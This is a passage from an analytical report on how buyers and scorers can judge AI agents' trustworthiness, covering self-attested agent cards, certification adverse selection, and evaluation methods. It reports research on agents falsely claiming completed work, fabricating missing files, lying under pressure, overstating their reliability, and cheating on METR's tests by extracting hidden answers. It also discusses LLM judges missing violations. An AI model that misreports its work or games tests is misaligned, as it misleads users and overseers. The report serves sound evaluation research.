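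Charging every supplier to make the claim doesn't necessarily help. If the claim brings each supplier $3,000 in extra profit, prompt and slow suppliers will both pay a $500 fee to make it. Making the claim has to cost liars more than it costs honest suppliers.

A penalty for false claims can separate prompt suppliers from slow ones if, like the supplier's bond, it is large enough. Say a buyer or regulator catches 20 per cent of false claims and the penalty is $10,000. The expected penalty is $2,000, so a slow supplier that gains $3,000 by lying still comes out $1,000 ahead on average. If the penalty rises to $20,000, or the chance of getting caught to 40 per cent, the expected penalty becomes $4,000. That exceeds the gain from lying, so slow suppliers leave the claim out.

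Honest suppliers must also find the claim worth making. If investigators wrongly condemn 5 per cent of true claims, a prompt supplier facing the $20,000 penalty expects to lose $1,000 and still gains $2,000 overall. At 20 per cent, it expects to lose $4,000 and, like a slow supplier, will stay silent. Let G be the gain from the claim, F the penalty, q the chance that a false claim leads to a penalty and r the chance that a true one does. Only prompt suppliers make the claim when rF < G < qF. If investigators are as likely to punish honest suppliers as dishonest ones, no penalty, however heavy, can meet this condition.

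In practice, suppliers differ in how much they would gain from a false claim, so a penalty may deter only some of them. If it stops 20 of the 30 slow suppliers from claiming to be prompt, 80 suppliers still make the claim, and 70 of them are prompt. A buyer who picks one of those 80 has an 87.5 per cent chance of prompt delivery, up from 70 per cent without the penalty.

False claims are easier to catch when they are specific. Anyone can check the dates to show that a promise of four-day delivery was false, but "fast, reliable delivery" is much harder to disprove. A2A requires a description of each skill but doesn't require it to be measurable, so a supplier can choose wording that nobody could prove false.

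### Edelman's study of website certificates

Trust seals on websites show what can happen when a certifier relies on applicants' own claims. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examined TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer of privacy seals. Websites paid TRUSTe up to $7,999 a year for a seal they could display where customers registered or paid.

A seal should raise a customer's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. To test whether they were, Edelman used data on sites' behaviour from SiteAdvisor, a company whose automated systems visited websites, entered a new email address in each form and counted the messages that followed. The systems also installed programs from the sites on virtual computers and looked for spyware. He compared the results with the membership lists of TRUSTe and a stricter rival, BBBOnLine,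 for about half a million popular sites.

| Group of sites | Number of sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The association held when Edelman controlled for traffic and type of domain. It was weaker but still present among sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests. BBBOnLine's members did better than other sites, but with only three failures, the difference was not statistically significant.

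Edelman attributes the TRUSTe result to adverse selection, in which a label attracts the applicants who least deserve it. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments and was paid by the sites it certified. It had revoked two certificates in ten years. Between January 2003 and the time of the study, it received 3,416 complaints and concluded that none required a member to change anything. Dishonest sites therefore faced almost no chance of detection and almost no penalty, and the fee did not deter them.

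If the seal was worthless, customers should eventually have ignored it and sites should have stopped paying for it. Edelman suggests that reputable early members gave the seal a good name, which later members could exploit because some customers learned slowly. By his measure, none of the 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 per cent of the 1,554 members in January 2006. This history is less certain than the main comparison because he judged past members by their behaviour at the time of his study.

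TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion before this version appeared, replying that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant first had to change its policies, practices or website. These figures show that TRUSTe reviewed applicants, but not that it turned away the right ones. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for things TRUSTe's rules did not prohibit, so a site could send hundreds of emails a week and still qualify for the seal. Edelman accepts this but argues that customers read the seal as a general sign of good conduct. He also discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

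For agents, the closest parallel is a voluntary tier that operators enter by assessing themselves and paying a fee. Operators whose agents look doubtful may have the most to gain from it, and a scorer that depends on their fees has little reason to refuse them. Agent cards are a weaker parallel. A2A operators publish them so that others can find and contact their agents, good or bad, so a card is more likely to be uninformative than a warning sign. Purchasing agents could also record every broken promise and might learn faster than web customers did. Someone could repeat Edelman's design by running the same tests on agents with and without a given label and comparing how often they fail.

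### The case for self-declaration

Thorough vetting is slow, and many agents will never get it. When Edelman wrote, BBBOnLine reported only 631 privacy certificates and had a backlog of applicants. It later closed the programme to new applicants. Its separate reliability seal had about 50,000 members, but they received less scrutiny and were somewhat less trustworthy. Lane estimates that a company can publish a valid agent card in twenty minutes, so a new supplier with no customers can do it on its first day. But a declaration alone doesn't show that an agent is active, as many registrations under ERC-8004 are idle.

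Some declarations are believable without any check because they work against whoever makes them. If the hardware supplier writes that it doesn't deliver outside Australia, it gives up foreign orders. It has little reason to invent that restriction, so a buyer in Singapore can believe it and look elsewhere.

Outsiders can also test a specific declaration, for instance by sending the agent requests that match its listed skills. Staufer and colleagues describe a case involving Perplexity, which publishes the names its web crawlers use to identify themselves. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, reported that Perplexity also used undeclared crawlers with generic names to get around blocks. Without the published names, it would have been harder to show that these crawlers were undeclared.

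A written promise is worth more when an authority can punish whoever breaks it. In 2004 TRUSTe investigated complaints about a company called Gratis Internet and cleared it. Edelman recounts that litigation by New York's attorney general later revealed that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users, contrary to its own privacy policy. The policy hadn't protected those users, but the attorney general could hold Gratis to it. An operator can lose money and customers over a false statement, but it is harder to impose a similar penalty on an AI model that misdescribes its own conduct.

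A buyer can create its own penalty for a broken promise by copying the developer's claim into the contract. Suppose the hardware supplier gains $3,000 by breaking a promise. The buyer will certainly notice if the servers arrive late, so a late-delivery penalty of $3,500 makes the four-day promise credible, provided the buyer can collect it. The supplier may also promise that its agent won't reveal the buyer's budget to a rival bidder. If the buyer would discover only 5 per cent of such leaks, the penalty would have to exceed $60,000, three times the value of the order. Few suppliers would agree to that, so the buyer needs evidence of how the agent behaves to judge the second promise.

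## Can an agent's own account of its behaviour be believed?

Operators write agent cards, but an agent can also describe itself when asked. If the purchasing agent questions the hardware supplier's agent, the supplier's agent might state a disposition ("I never quote stock we don't have"), report on its work ("all forty servers have left the warehouse") or estimate its own reliability ("there is a 95 per cent chance of delivery by Thursday"). These are self-attested claims too, but an AI model produces them, and they can be false even if nobody at the supplier means to deceive the buyer.

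### Statements of disposition

In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), Han, Kocielnik and colleagues gave 12 language models personality questionnaires and then tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, the model answered a moral dilemma, saw a user's contrary opinion and could then change its answer. Only about 24 per cent of the links between the models' self-reported traits and their behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent ran in the direction that studies of people would predict, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The largest Qwen model did better, at 82 per cent.

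Even if traits worked differently in models than in people, a model's answers about its traits could still be useful to a buyer if they predicted its behaviour. But the buyer would have to measure each model's behaviour to learn what its answers meant, and would then have little reason to ask the model about itself.

The researchers also told the models to adopt personalities. An instruction to be agreeable greatly raised self-reported agreeableness (a regression coefficient of 3.95) but barely changed how often the models gave in to the user (0.03, not significant). An operator writes its agent's standing instructions, so the operator could add one sentence that improves the agent's answers to a trust questionnaire without changing its behaviour.

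Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, asked models whether they agreed with each of 56 values in 132 settings, such as health in Nigeria. The models then chose between two written actions, one that fitted the value and one that went against it. GPT-4o-mini had the best overall score, yet its choice contradicted its stated view in 1,144 of 7,392 cases, or about 15 per cent. Because the actions were multiple-choice answers, the experiment shows that models' written choices can contradict their stated views, but not how models act when they have tools and a task.

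Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this more directly in *Strangers to Themselves*. Their nine evaluations covered behaviour such as giving in to pushback, breaking company policy and lying under pressure. They measured how often each model did these things in different situations, then asked the model to predict its own rates. The sample had twelve entries from six laboratories, including three leading models run both with and without extended reasoning. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions tracked the measured rates perfectly, and 0 that they didn't track them at all.

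| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing its own results in other situations | 0.19 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
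| Other models, about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
| The measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

A model's statements about itself were therefore no better a guide to its behaviour than its statements about AI agents in general. Asking about "you" mainly made the answer more flattering. Where a high rate of a behaviour was harmful, models gave themselves a rate about 15 percentage points lower than they gave a generic agent. On some evaluations they denied the behaviour almost uniformly. For instance, Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer under pushback, whatever the subject.

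Larger models did not predict themselves significantly better, although the data can't rule out a small improvement. Several of the leading models behaved almost identically in every agentic test, so there was little variation to predict. The finding is therefore better supported for text questions than for long tasks with tools, which are closer to what the supplier's agent does.

### When models describe themselves correctly

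Some models can describe behaviour that they acquired in training. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models into a habit without training them to describe it. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built on this work in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, training one model to prefer risky gambles and another to write insecure code. When they asked about these habits, 100 per cent of the first model's answers and 85 per cent of the second's showed awareness of the training. The ability was specific to each habit. When the researchers transferred the internal change behind one model's self-description to the other subject, only 10 to 22 per cent of answers showed such awareness.

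Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, found a similar effect for harmful conduct in general. They trained versions of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which can make a model harmful well beyond those subjects, and then retrained them on correct material. Across 15 versions, the models' ratings of their own harmfulness closely matched the order of their measured harmfulness, with a rank correlation of 0.79.

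This result probably differs from Blandfort and Pawar's because the models had to report different things. Vaugrante and colleagues compared versions of three models after training had changed them drastically, and asked broad questions such as whether the model was harmless or harmful. Blandfort and Pawar asked in which situations an ordinary model would misbehave, and how often. A model might be able to report that it has become harmful but not predict which customers it will mislead. A buyer choosing between two ordinary sales agents needs that kind of prediction, which is harder to make.

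The second round of training also shows how a self-report can mislead a scorer. In the versions that had learned wrong trivia, self-rated harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, while measured harmfulness fell only from 0.71 to 0.43. The gap was largest in the smaller models. If the supplier retrained an agent after an incident and asked for the agent's old tier to be restored, the agent might describe itself as repaired before it was.

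Researchers also disagree about whether models have special access to their own workings. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same data. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can in some circumstances answer questions about their internal states accurately. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a study in which models predicted their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is, no better than they predicted that of other models. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a simple statistical classifier given only the input matched the model's performance, so apparent introspection may not require access to internal states. Even if it were well established that models can report an internal state, this would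 not show that they can forecast their conduct across hundreds of deals.

### Reports of completed work

A report of completed work should be easier to get right than a forecast, because the agent usually has the record of its actions available. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether agents use that record. They gave 12 recent models five file-review jobs, such as a security audit or a check of mathematical proofs, and asked them to say how they had scoped the review. All the files fitted within each model's context window. The researchers then compared the final report with the log of tool calls, counting a file as covered if even one line unique to it had reached the model.

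| Outcome | Runs out of 1,140 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Covered every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| Missed files and said so | 152 | 13.3% |
| Missed files and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% |
| Missed files and claimed a full review | 409 | 35.9% |

Even if all 366 complete runs claimed a full review, the 409 false claims would outnumber them, so such a claim would be true at most 47 per cent of the time. The false claims also hid real failures. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58 per cent of them, compared with 32 per cent for agents that covered every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed 77 per cent, but they had warned their users.

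These rates don't carry over to all work. Smyth and colleagues chose large, scattered collections of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaiming, and they used only five jobs.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of the rate in ordinary use. The researchers took 435 reports from real conversations between software developers and coding agents and checked each against the record of the work. In 162 reports (37 per cent), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the record supported. The share of individual claims that were false was lower, because the average report contained nearly six checkable claims.

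Few of these agents had invented their work outright. In a separate set of 339 disputed claims, 69 per cent overstated the results of real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the result to the wrong repository. Another reported that a new version of a service was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had examined the old version. The supplier's agent could make the same kind of mistake by reporting that forty servers had left the warehouse when it had only printed the labels.

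Agents misreport more when they can't do the job. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 11 models on tasks with broken tools or missing files. When the file-reading tool didn't work, models answered without mentioning the failure in between 27.5 per cent of cases (GPT-4.1) and 97.5 per cent (Kimi K2). In other tasks, some models couldn't download a document, so they made one up, saved it and presented it as the real one. Nobody had asked them to deceive, and changing the instructions to discourage it helped only a little.

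*DecepEval* (2026) found more deception when instructions pressured the agent to report success than when they were neutral, in all three of its types of task. In one case, the agent correctly noted that it had not completed a required security check, then reported the procedure as finished. An operator that tells its sales agent never to disappoint a customer may unintentionally create similar pressure.

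### Estimates of the agent's own reliability

An agent that can't guarantee success might still estimate its chance of success accurately. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested this with three models on 100 programming tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. One copy of a model wrote a solution. Another copy, which couldn't run the tests, then examined the solution and estimated the chance that it was correct.

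| Model | Actual success rate | Average estimate | Ranking accuracy | Ranking accuracy when told to look for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Ranking accuracy is the chance that a successful solution receives a higher estimate than a failed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. If an agent estimates a 73 per cent chance of success on average but succeeds 35 per cent of the time, a buyer can correct for this steady overconfidence by scaling the estimates down. Ranking accuracy matters because if good and bad solutions receive much the same estimates, the buyer still won't know which orders to check after scaling.

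Telling the model to look for bugs lowered the estimates and brought them closer to the truth. For GPT-5.2-Codex, its estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad solutions, so the buyer could have achieved the same by subtracting a fixed amount from each one. The other two models' estimates fell further for bad solutions, which is more useful, but with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

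Doubts during the work were no more informative. Claude's average estimate was 58 per cent a quarter of the way through and 17 per cent three quarters of the way through, but it fell for successful and failed attempts alike.

Training may improve an agent's estimates of whether it will succeed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a method that has an agent attempt each task several times and trains its confidence at every step against whether that attempt succeeded. The method made a weak agent's confidence a reliable early signal of the outcome in several environments. The training requires records of real outcomes, so the estimates depend on behavioural evidence. A buyer would also need to check them against new outcomes, because an operator that controls the training could train the agent to give reassuring numbers instead of accurate ones.

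### Why statements and behaviour come apart

A language model produces answers about itself the same way it produces any other text. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn a general picture of AI assistants from what people have written about them, and that nothing in standard training rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies. This would explain why a model's answers fit other models almost as well as they fit the model itself. In Han and colleagues' experiment, models trained to follow instructions answered questions about their personality more consistently than versions without that training, but their answers still predicted their behaviour poorly.

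Training may also reward reassurance directly. A grader scores the model's output, and higher scores make similar output more likely. If the grader sees only the final report, a claim to have read every file may score better than an admission that twelve remain, and it takes less work than reading them. Smyth and colleagues consider this a likely cause of the false reports, though they did not test it. They note that when OpenAI's o3 model made false claims about its own actions, the company blamed graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still claimed a full review in 48 per cent of their incomplete runs.

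Another possibility is that the model never had to learn the difference between doing the work and saying it is done. If training tasks are easy enough that the agent always finishes them, both earn the same reward. The difference matters only when the agent is deployed on a longer or more tedious job, which it might report as done without finishing.

An explanation given afterwards has a further weakness because the model writes it as new text. Smyth and colleagues cite research in which models' written reasoning left out what had driven their answers. If the purchasing agent asks why a quote was so high, the supplier's agent may give a plausible reason, such as a chip shortage, that had nothing to do with how it set the price.

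Tendencies may be even harder to report. Blandfort and Pawar reason that a model's answer to one prompt arises in a single computation, which training could teach it to describe. But how often it misleads customers depends on thousands of separate conversations, so no single computation contains that rate. When they trained models on records of their own behaviour, the models got better at predicting that type of behaviour, but the training also changed it, so the models were partly describing how they had behaved before.

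### What a self-report can do in a tier decision

Self-reports can help a scorer choose what to test. Blandfort and Pawar got a correlation of 0.22 when they asked models which of two situations was more likely to produce a behaviour, compared with 0.04 when they asked for a rate. A scorer could ask the supplier's agent whether sales agents in general are more likely to promise out-of-stock items for a rush order or a large one, then test the likelier case first. Asking about agents in general avoids much of the flattery in self-reports, and a wrong answer wastes only a few tests.

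An agent's doubts can also help a person choose which orders to review first, if the scorer has confirmed that the orders the agent marks as doubtful go wrong more often. Without that check, a low estimate may mean as little as Claude's did.

Admissions of fault are more believable than assurances because they usually go against the interests of the agent's side, but they still need checking. Yang and colleagues collected 395 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them. The records showed what was wrong with 339 of these but weren't enough to settle the other 56. Because the researchers selected cases in which the agent gave way, the figures don't show how often a challenge brings out the truth. Models also abandon correct answers when challenged, so a buyer who insists that an agent made a mistake may get a false confession.

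An agent's self-report can't certify its good conduct. An agent that says "I would refuse" should earn no credit towards a higher tier for saying so, because models that often misbehave give the same assurance as models that rarely do. If it says "the tests pass", that should count only after someone has checked the log. Using GPT-6 Astra and detailed instructions on what to look for, Yang and colleagues' automated checker caught 87 per cent of the unfaithful claims in a sample of reports. The same model caught 60 per cent when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. Both versions needed the record of the work as well as the report.

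A scheme that lowers an agent's tier whenever it admits a fault gives operators a reason to train their agents to hide faults. The penalty for hiding a fault must account for the chance that it goes undetected. If the scorer discovers one hidden fault in four, the penalty for each one discovered must be more than four times the penalty for admitting a fault.

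## How does an outside party score an agent's behaviour?

An outside party can send an agent requests and grade what it does in response. AgentTrust, an open-source tool, does this by grading an agent against its own card. The tool's developers explain the method in *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026), a post about work still in development on the blog of the software company Red Hat. The tool is unrelated to the security software of the same name in *AgentTrust* (2026).

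### AgentTrust's test of a weather agent

Red Hat's example is a weather agent whose card lists one skill, looking up current conditions in cities. AgentTrust reads the card and writes test requests, called probes, in three categories. In-scope probes ask for something on the card, such as the weather in Paris. Out-of-scope probes ask for something unrelated, such as scheduling a meeting, and the agent should refuse. Near-miss probes sound like the listed skill but fall outside it. For example, "How much snow did Boston have last winter?" is a weather question, but a lookup of current conditions can't answer it.

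AgentTrust sends each probe to the running agent as an ordinary user message. Conventional software tests often replace the language model with a stand-in, so they can miss faults in how the model behaves. *Behavioral testing for AI agents* (Donheiser, 2026) describes a hypothetical updated agent that passes all such tests but, once in use, runs a web search whenever someone writes "Hello".

AgentTrust scores an agent on its replies and its trace, the log of steps and tool calls the agent made while handling a probe. An LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's output, rates each reply from 0 to 1 with a separate rubric for each category. For the trace, AgentTrust uses the tools the agent calls on in-scope probes as a baseline, and an LLM judge decides whether each tool fits a skill on the card.

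AgentTrust keeps the reply's score if the trace shows no violation and halves it if the agent used a declared tool on a request outside its scope. If the agent answered an in-scope probe from what the model learned in training, without using its usual tool, the probe scores 0. Red Hat calls this "parametric override". If the agent used a tool that fits nothing on its card, even once, the whole agent scores 0.

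Suppose the weather agent receives six probes. The text scores below are invented, but the adjustments follow Red Hat's rules.

| Probe | Category | What the agent does | Text score | Tool called | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather in Paris | In scope | Reports current conditions | 0.95 | Weather lookup | 0.95 |
| Weather in London | In scope | Reports current conditions | 0.95 | Weather lookup | 0.95 |
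| Weather in Tokyo | In scope | Describes Tokyo's usual climate | 0.70 | None | 0 |
| Schedule a meeting | Out of scope | Refuses | 1.00 | None | 1.00 |
| Hiking trails near Denver | Out of scope | Suggests trails and adds the weather | 0.30 | Weather lookup | 0.15 |
| Snow in Boston last winter | Near miss | Refuses | 0.90 | Weather lookup | 0.45 |
| **Average** | | | **0.80** | | **0.58** |

Red Hat's post has no formula for combining the probes, so the table uses a plain average. If a high tier required 0.75, the agent would qualify when the scorer read only its replies, but fail when the scorer also read the trace. The two scores differ most on the Tokyo probe. The judge gives the reply 0.70 because it is sensible and on topic, but the user asked about today's weather and the agent never looked it up.

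Oddly, halving the score deducts the most from the replies that read best. The agent loses 0.45 on the Boston probe, where it refused after an unnecessary lookup, but only 0.15 on the Denver probe, where it answered a question it should have refused.

Now suppose the agent opens the user's calendar before refusing to schedule the meeting, using a tool that matches nothing on its card. Its reply doesn't change, so the average for text stays at 0.80, but the score that includes the trace falls from 0.58 to 0.

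This rule is reasonable because an average could hide a serious problem. A weather agent that reads calendars may be passing on private information, but if it did this on one probe and answered 99 others perfectly, it would still average 0.99. However, the rule also makes the score depend heavily on a single decision by the judge. A weather agent may need a tool that converts "Paris" into map coordinates, and a strict judge might decide that this tool fits nothing on the card. If the judge wrongly rejects one legitimate tool in a hundred, and its errors are independent, an honest agent with 20 tools has an 18 per cent chance of scoring 0.

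Red Hat says that agents with dozens of tools are an open problem for another reason. In-scope probes may never call some of the legitimate tools, which leaves the baseline incomplete. The method also covers only single requests, each with one reply. The hardware supplier's agent might respond well to each message and still mislead a buyer over a long negotiation, for example by quoting a low price and adding charges once the buyer has turned down other suppliers.

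One weakness of using the card as the standard is that the operator writes it. If the supplier described its agent as one that "helps businesses with their needs", hardly any request would be out of scope. The method also tests whether the agent keeps to its role, not whether it does the job well. The weather agent could look up Paris and report the wrong temperature without being marked down under the published trace rules.

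### What the trace adds

Red Hat calls an agent a black box if the scorer sees only its messages, and a white box if the scorer can also see which tools it used. The purchasing company could send probes to the supplier's agent without asking anyone, but it would need the supplier's cooperation to read the trace of tool use, and a way to check that the supplier hadn't edited it. The black-box score of 0.80 is therefore closer to what an ordinary buyer could obtain.

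Some faults can't appear in a black-box test. *trajectory-judge* (2026) used pairs of runs that were identical except for one planted fault. In one pair, the agent refunded the right amount both times but skipped the required eligibility check in one run. The replies were the same, so a judge that saw only the request and the reply couldn't tell the runs apart. A judge that saw the steps flagged only the faulty run.

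Seeing the agent's steps helped a judge much less when the fault was in the reply itself. When the researchers planted an invented promise, the judge that checked each step scored 0.18 at telling the faulty run from the clean one, compared with 0.16 for the judge that saw only the reply. The supplier's agent might look up its stock correctly and still promise servers it doesn't have. A judge that only confirms that the lookup took place will miss this, so a scorer has to compare the promise with the stock records.

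Agents that get the right result often break rules along the way. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 traces in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, had earned full marks on a benchmark that checks the outcome and the agent's final message. In 48 of them (83 per cent), the agent had broken at least one procedural rule. Many breaches were minor. The most common was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which needn't affect the outcome. A scorer who gave every breach equal weight would fail nearly every agent, so scorers need to rank the rules by how much harm a breach can do.

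An LLM judge can miss safety violations even when it has the full trace. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a judge based on Gemini 3 Flash received the full conversation, every tool call and the source code of a grading program. It missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the complete grading system found, and sometimes excused the agent's behaviour. When the researchers added the server's logs, the judge missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. The complete system caught the violations with fixed rules that compared the details of each tool call with what the task allowed.

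The miss rate is imprecise because it is based on only 27 violations, but it still supports using a program to check any rule that a program can check. In the weather example, a program can establish whether the agent called the lookup tool. Deciding whether "hiking trails" falls within "current weather conditions" requires interpreting meaning, and Red Hat says that fixed rules haven't yet been shown to work on such questions. It also warns that the judge and the agent may have the same blind spots, and that an agent could learn to write replies that appeal to an LLM judge.

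*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within an authorised scope when under pressure to reach a goal, combines a mechanical check with an LLM judge. It records a violation in a run if the mechanical check proves one or the judge finds one, so a lenient judge can't excuse a proven violation. To report a violation, the judge must cite a specific tool call and the part of the scope that it crossed, so a person can check the verdict.

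### Scoring rules can decide the result

Two scorers can read the same trace and disagree because their rules differ. Suppose the weather agent tries to open a payroll file and the system refuses access. Red Hat leaves out any tool call that returns an error, reasoning that the error reflects the reliability of the system behind the tool and not the agent's behaviour. Read literally, this rule would excuse the payroll attempt. *ScopeBench* counts the attempt as a violation even though it failed. *ScopeBench*'s rule makes more sense for a trust tier, since the agent did try to open the file and might succeed on a system with weaker controls.

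Rules about cheating can matter even more, as METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, found in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate the model's 50 per cent time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains this as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. The estimate comes from more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

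METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it slipped code that revealed the hidden tests into its trial submissions. METR calculated the model's time horizon under three rules.

| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
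|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

The largest estimate is about 24 times the smallest, although the model's work was the same. At 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would rank about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

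How a scorer counts cheating can affect which tier an agent enters. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, solving 50 honestly, failing 30 and cheating on 20. Its success rate is 50 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success and 62.5 per cent if the scorer discards those tasks. If the tier's threshold is 60 per cent, the agent would qualify under the second and third rules but not the first.

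How to score cheating depends on what the relying party wants to know. A buyer who wants honest work should follow the standard rule and count cheating as failure. For someone worried about what a model could do at its best, that rule may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might have succeeded without cheating. Discarding the cheating attempts can remove the most useful evidence. It would have left METR with no data for several of its informative long tasks, which is why the resulting estimate is so uncertain.

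A buyer can't tell from any of the three numbers how often the model cheats. For a trust tier, that rate may matter more than the time horizon, so a scorer should report it separately. The scorer should also report the instructions it gave the model, because METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

An agent can also earn credit for the wrong ability without breaking any rules. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a task in which agents had to search for the shortest procedure for sorting 16 items by comparing pairs. One agent received full marks for reproducing the best known solution, which uses 60 comparisons and was already public. This showed that the agent could recall or find a published answer, but not that it could discover one. The proposed remedy is to use a new problem with no published solution.

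### Independent scores based on documents

An outside party's score need not be based on the agent's behaviour. A supplier that runs AgentTrust on its own agent gets behavioural evidence, but that evidence is still first-party.

*AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, June 2026) rated 100 agents on how exposed they were to attack, how much damage an attacker could do by taking them over, and how strong their defences were. It found that only 11 per cent of agents combined high exposure with strong defences.

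| | Strong defences | Weak defences |
|---|---|---|
| **High exposure** | 11% | 40% |
| **Low exposure** | 33% | 16% |

Help Net Security's headline, *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar*, is misleading, because 44 per cent of the agents met the study's threshold for strong defences. Three quarters of those fell outside the 11 per cent only because they were less exposed to attack, which most buyers would consider an advantage.

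Adversa AI, a company that sells security testing and protection for agents, led the project. According to its *AIRQ Introduction*, a series of AI programs collects public documents about each agent, turns them into a profile, calculates the scores and checks them against the sources. People review any results that the programs flag and approve the final list. No step involves running the agents. The study is neither a penetration test nor a hands-on security audit, according to its home page, Adversa AI's *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, although the company called it an "in-depth end-to-end assessment" in its announcement, *AIRQ* (2026).

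Each agent can earn up to 3 points for each of five types of defence, and the quality of the evidence limits how many.

| Best evidence for the defence | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Published research, open code or certain compliance certificates | 3 |
| The developer's own technical documentation | 2 |
| Inference from how the agent is built | 1 |
| None | 0 |

These limits prevent a developer from earning full marks through its own claims alone. But an agent needs only 7 of the 15 points to count as well defended, and the developer's documentation can supply 10, so an agent could earn that label entirely through self-attested claims that an outsider has graded. If an independent laboratory contradicts the documentation, the scorer follows the documentation and notes the disagreement. Entries in official registers of software vulnerabilities rank as highly as the documentation, so a laboratory's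 finding carries more weight once it appears there.

The ratings do reflect some behaviour indirectly, because an agent's exposure score goes up if researchers have published a successful attack on it. This can make a well-studied agent look worse than one that nobody has examined, and Neelou and colleagues warn buyers not to treat a clean record as proof of safety.

The researchers also found that 83 per cent of the points awarded for defences had no public evidence behind them. Neelou told Help Net Security that "independent verification" in the study means evidence from public sources, not confidential documents from developers, so the other 17 per cent may rest on open code or a compliance certificate rather than a test of the defence. The researchers acknowledge that developers document controls faster than they enforce them, and plan to put more emphasis on evidence that a control blocks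 attacks.

The study calculates an agent's overall score as B × (A·D/7 + 5) / (A + 5), where A is exposure, B is potential damage and D is defences. When D is 7, the score equals B, whatever the exposure. At that level of defence, an agent with a potential damage of 8 out of 10 scores 8, and one with a potential damage of 2 scores 2. Adversa AI recommends reading scores of 6 or more as "minimal risk" and scores below 3 as "critical risk", so the agent that can do less damage gets the worse label. The company designed the score to reward powerful agents whose defences match their power, which makes it a poor trust score for a buyer who wants to know how much could go wrong.

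SecureAuth (2026), which sells software for controlling agents' identities and access, opened a free public registry in April and described it as an independent assessment. The *Agent Trust Registry* lists 159 agents, each with a trust score, information about its identity and governance, and advice on using it safely. SecureAuth says the scores come from "continuous profiling" and not from developers' self-assessments. It adds in a disclaimer that the scores depend on the information available at the time and are not a certification.

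"Continuous profiling" could mean watching agents at work or regularly rereading their documentation. SecureAuth describes its scoring methodology separately, and neither its announcement nor the registry's home page mentions running an agent to score it. The company's paid platform monitors what agents do inside customers' systems, but those pages don't say that the public scores use this monitoring. A buyer would need to find out what a score is based on before treating it as behavioural evidence.

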